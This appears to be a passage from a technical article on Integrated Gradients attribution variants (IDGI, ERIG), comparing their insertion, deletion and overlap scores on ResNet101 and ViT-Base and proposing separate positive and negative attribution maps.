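IDGI and ERIG rank the pixels B, C, A, the same order as the absolute gradient and re-calibrated IG-SG. On a linear model, all these repairs measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel and largely ignore how far that pixel moved from the reference. ERIG also gives a positive score to D, which the model ignores, because $e^0 = 1$, so it violates the dummy property, which all five methods with many references satisfy.

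### Sensitivity or direction

The ERIG experiments directly test restoring signs. The table gives results for ResNet101 (a convolutional network) and ViT-Base (a vision transformer). Higher scores are better for insertion and overlap with the object, and lower scores are better for deletion.

| Method | ResNet101: insertion | Deletion | Overlap | ViT-Base: insertion | Deletion | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
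| IG | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.078 | 0.535 | 0.649 | 0.054 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.021 | 0.692 | 0.494 | 0.007 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.162 | 0.693 | 0.490 | 0.120 |
| ERIG with gradient signs | 0.311 | 0.700 | 0.251 | 0.412 | 0.748 | 0.184 |

IDGI beat IG on insertion and deletion on all six networks in this study, which independently supports the claim that squared gradients help in such tests. ERIG did about as well as IDGI. Restoring the signs made insertion and deletion scores much worse, which is consistent with the finding that the five methods rely on absolute values in DiffID.

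*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* explains the pattern by the direction in which pixels push the output. Pixels on the object tend to push it the same way all along the path, while background pixels push it one way and then the other, so the background's signed contributions cancel and leave the object. But the network is still sensitive to the background at the end of the path, and insertion and deletion tests detect that sensitivity.

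Part of the gain in overlap may simply come from how the test scales and thresholds the maps. It rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 and marks the pixels above a series of thresholds. In a signed map, zero scores land near the middle of that scale, so low thresholds mark almost the whole picture, including the object. Restoring the signs lowered the share of correctly marked pixels on ResNet101 from 0.658 to 0.524, which fits this explanation.

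The signed variant is also an imperfect test of IG's signs because it multiplies the gradient's sign by the change in output. If the output falls during a step, a pixel with a positive gradient gets a negative score, whereas IG would give it a positive score if it became brighter during that step.

ERIG's largest reported gain is in stability, where it beat the next-best method by a factor of about 55 on average. However, a method that gave every pixel the same share would hardly react to small changes in the image either, and ERIG moves towards that extreme as $\tau$ rises. The noise measure also depends on the size of the scores. Dividing a map by 1,000 raises the measure by 6 without changing how the map looks, and ERIG leads by 6.7 to 10.5. The paper warns that low noise and high stability don't guarantee a faithful map.

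None of these experiments compares IDGI or ERIG with re-calibration, and their main results use a single black reference. Weighted Integrated Gradients combines several references, but it leaves negative scores in the map.

### Keeping both halves

A program can make a cleaner display without discarding negative evidence. It can average the positive and negative terms separately, dividing both by the number of all terms, and show two maps. For IG-Uniform in the four-pixel example, this gives:

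| Map | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive terms | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Negative terms | 0 | −0.96 | −0.36 | 0 | −1.32 |
| Both | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.6 |

The two maps add up to the signed map, so completeness still holds if the terms use IG's full distance to the reference. They also distinguish a pixel with no effect from one whose effects cancel. C's signed score is only −0.2, but the two maps show that its effect is positive for some references and negative for others. Keeping the maps separate requires no extra gradient evaluations.

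Random error still inflates both maps, as it does in re-calibration, so this display doesn't fix unreliable signs. Summing the signed scores within small patches would help with alternating signs. In the edge-filter example, the patch total is 0, which is correct for a flat region. But summing lowers the resolution, since the total doesn't show whether the pixels within a patch disagree.
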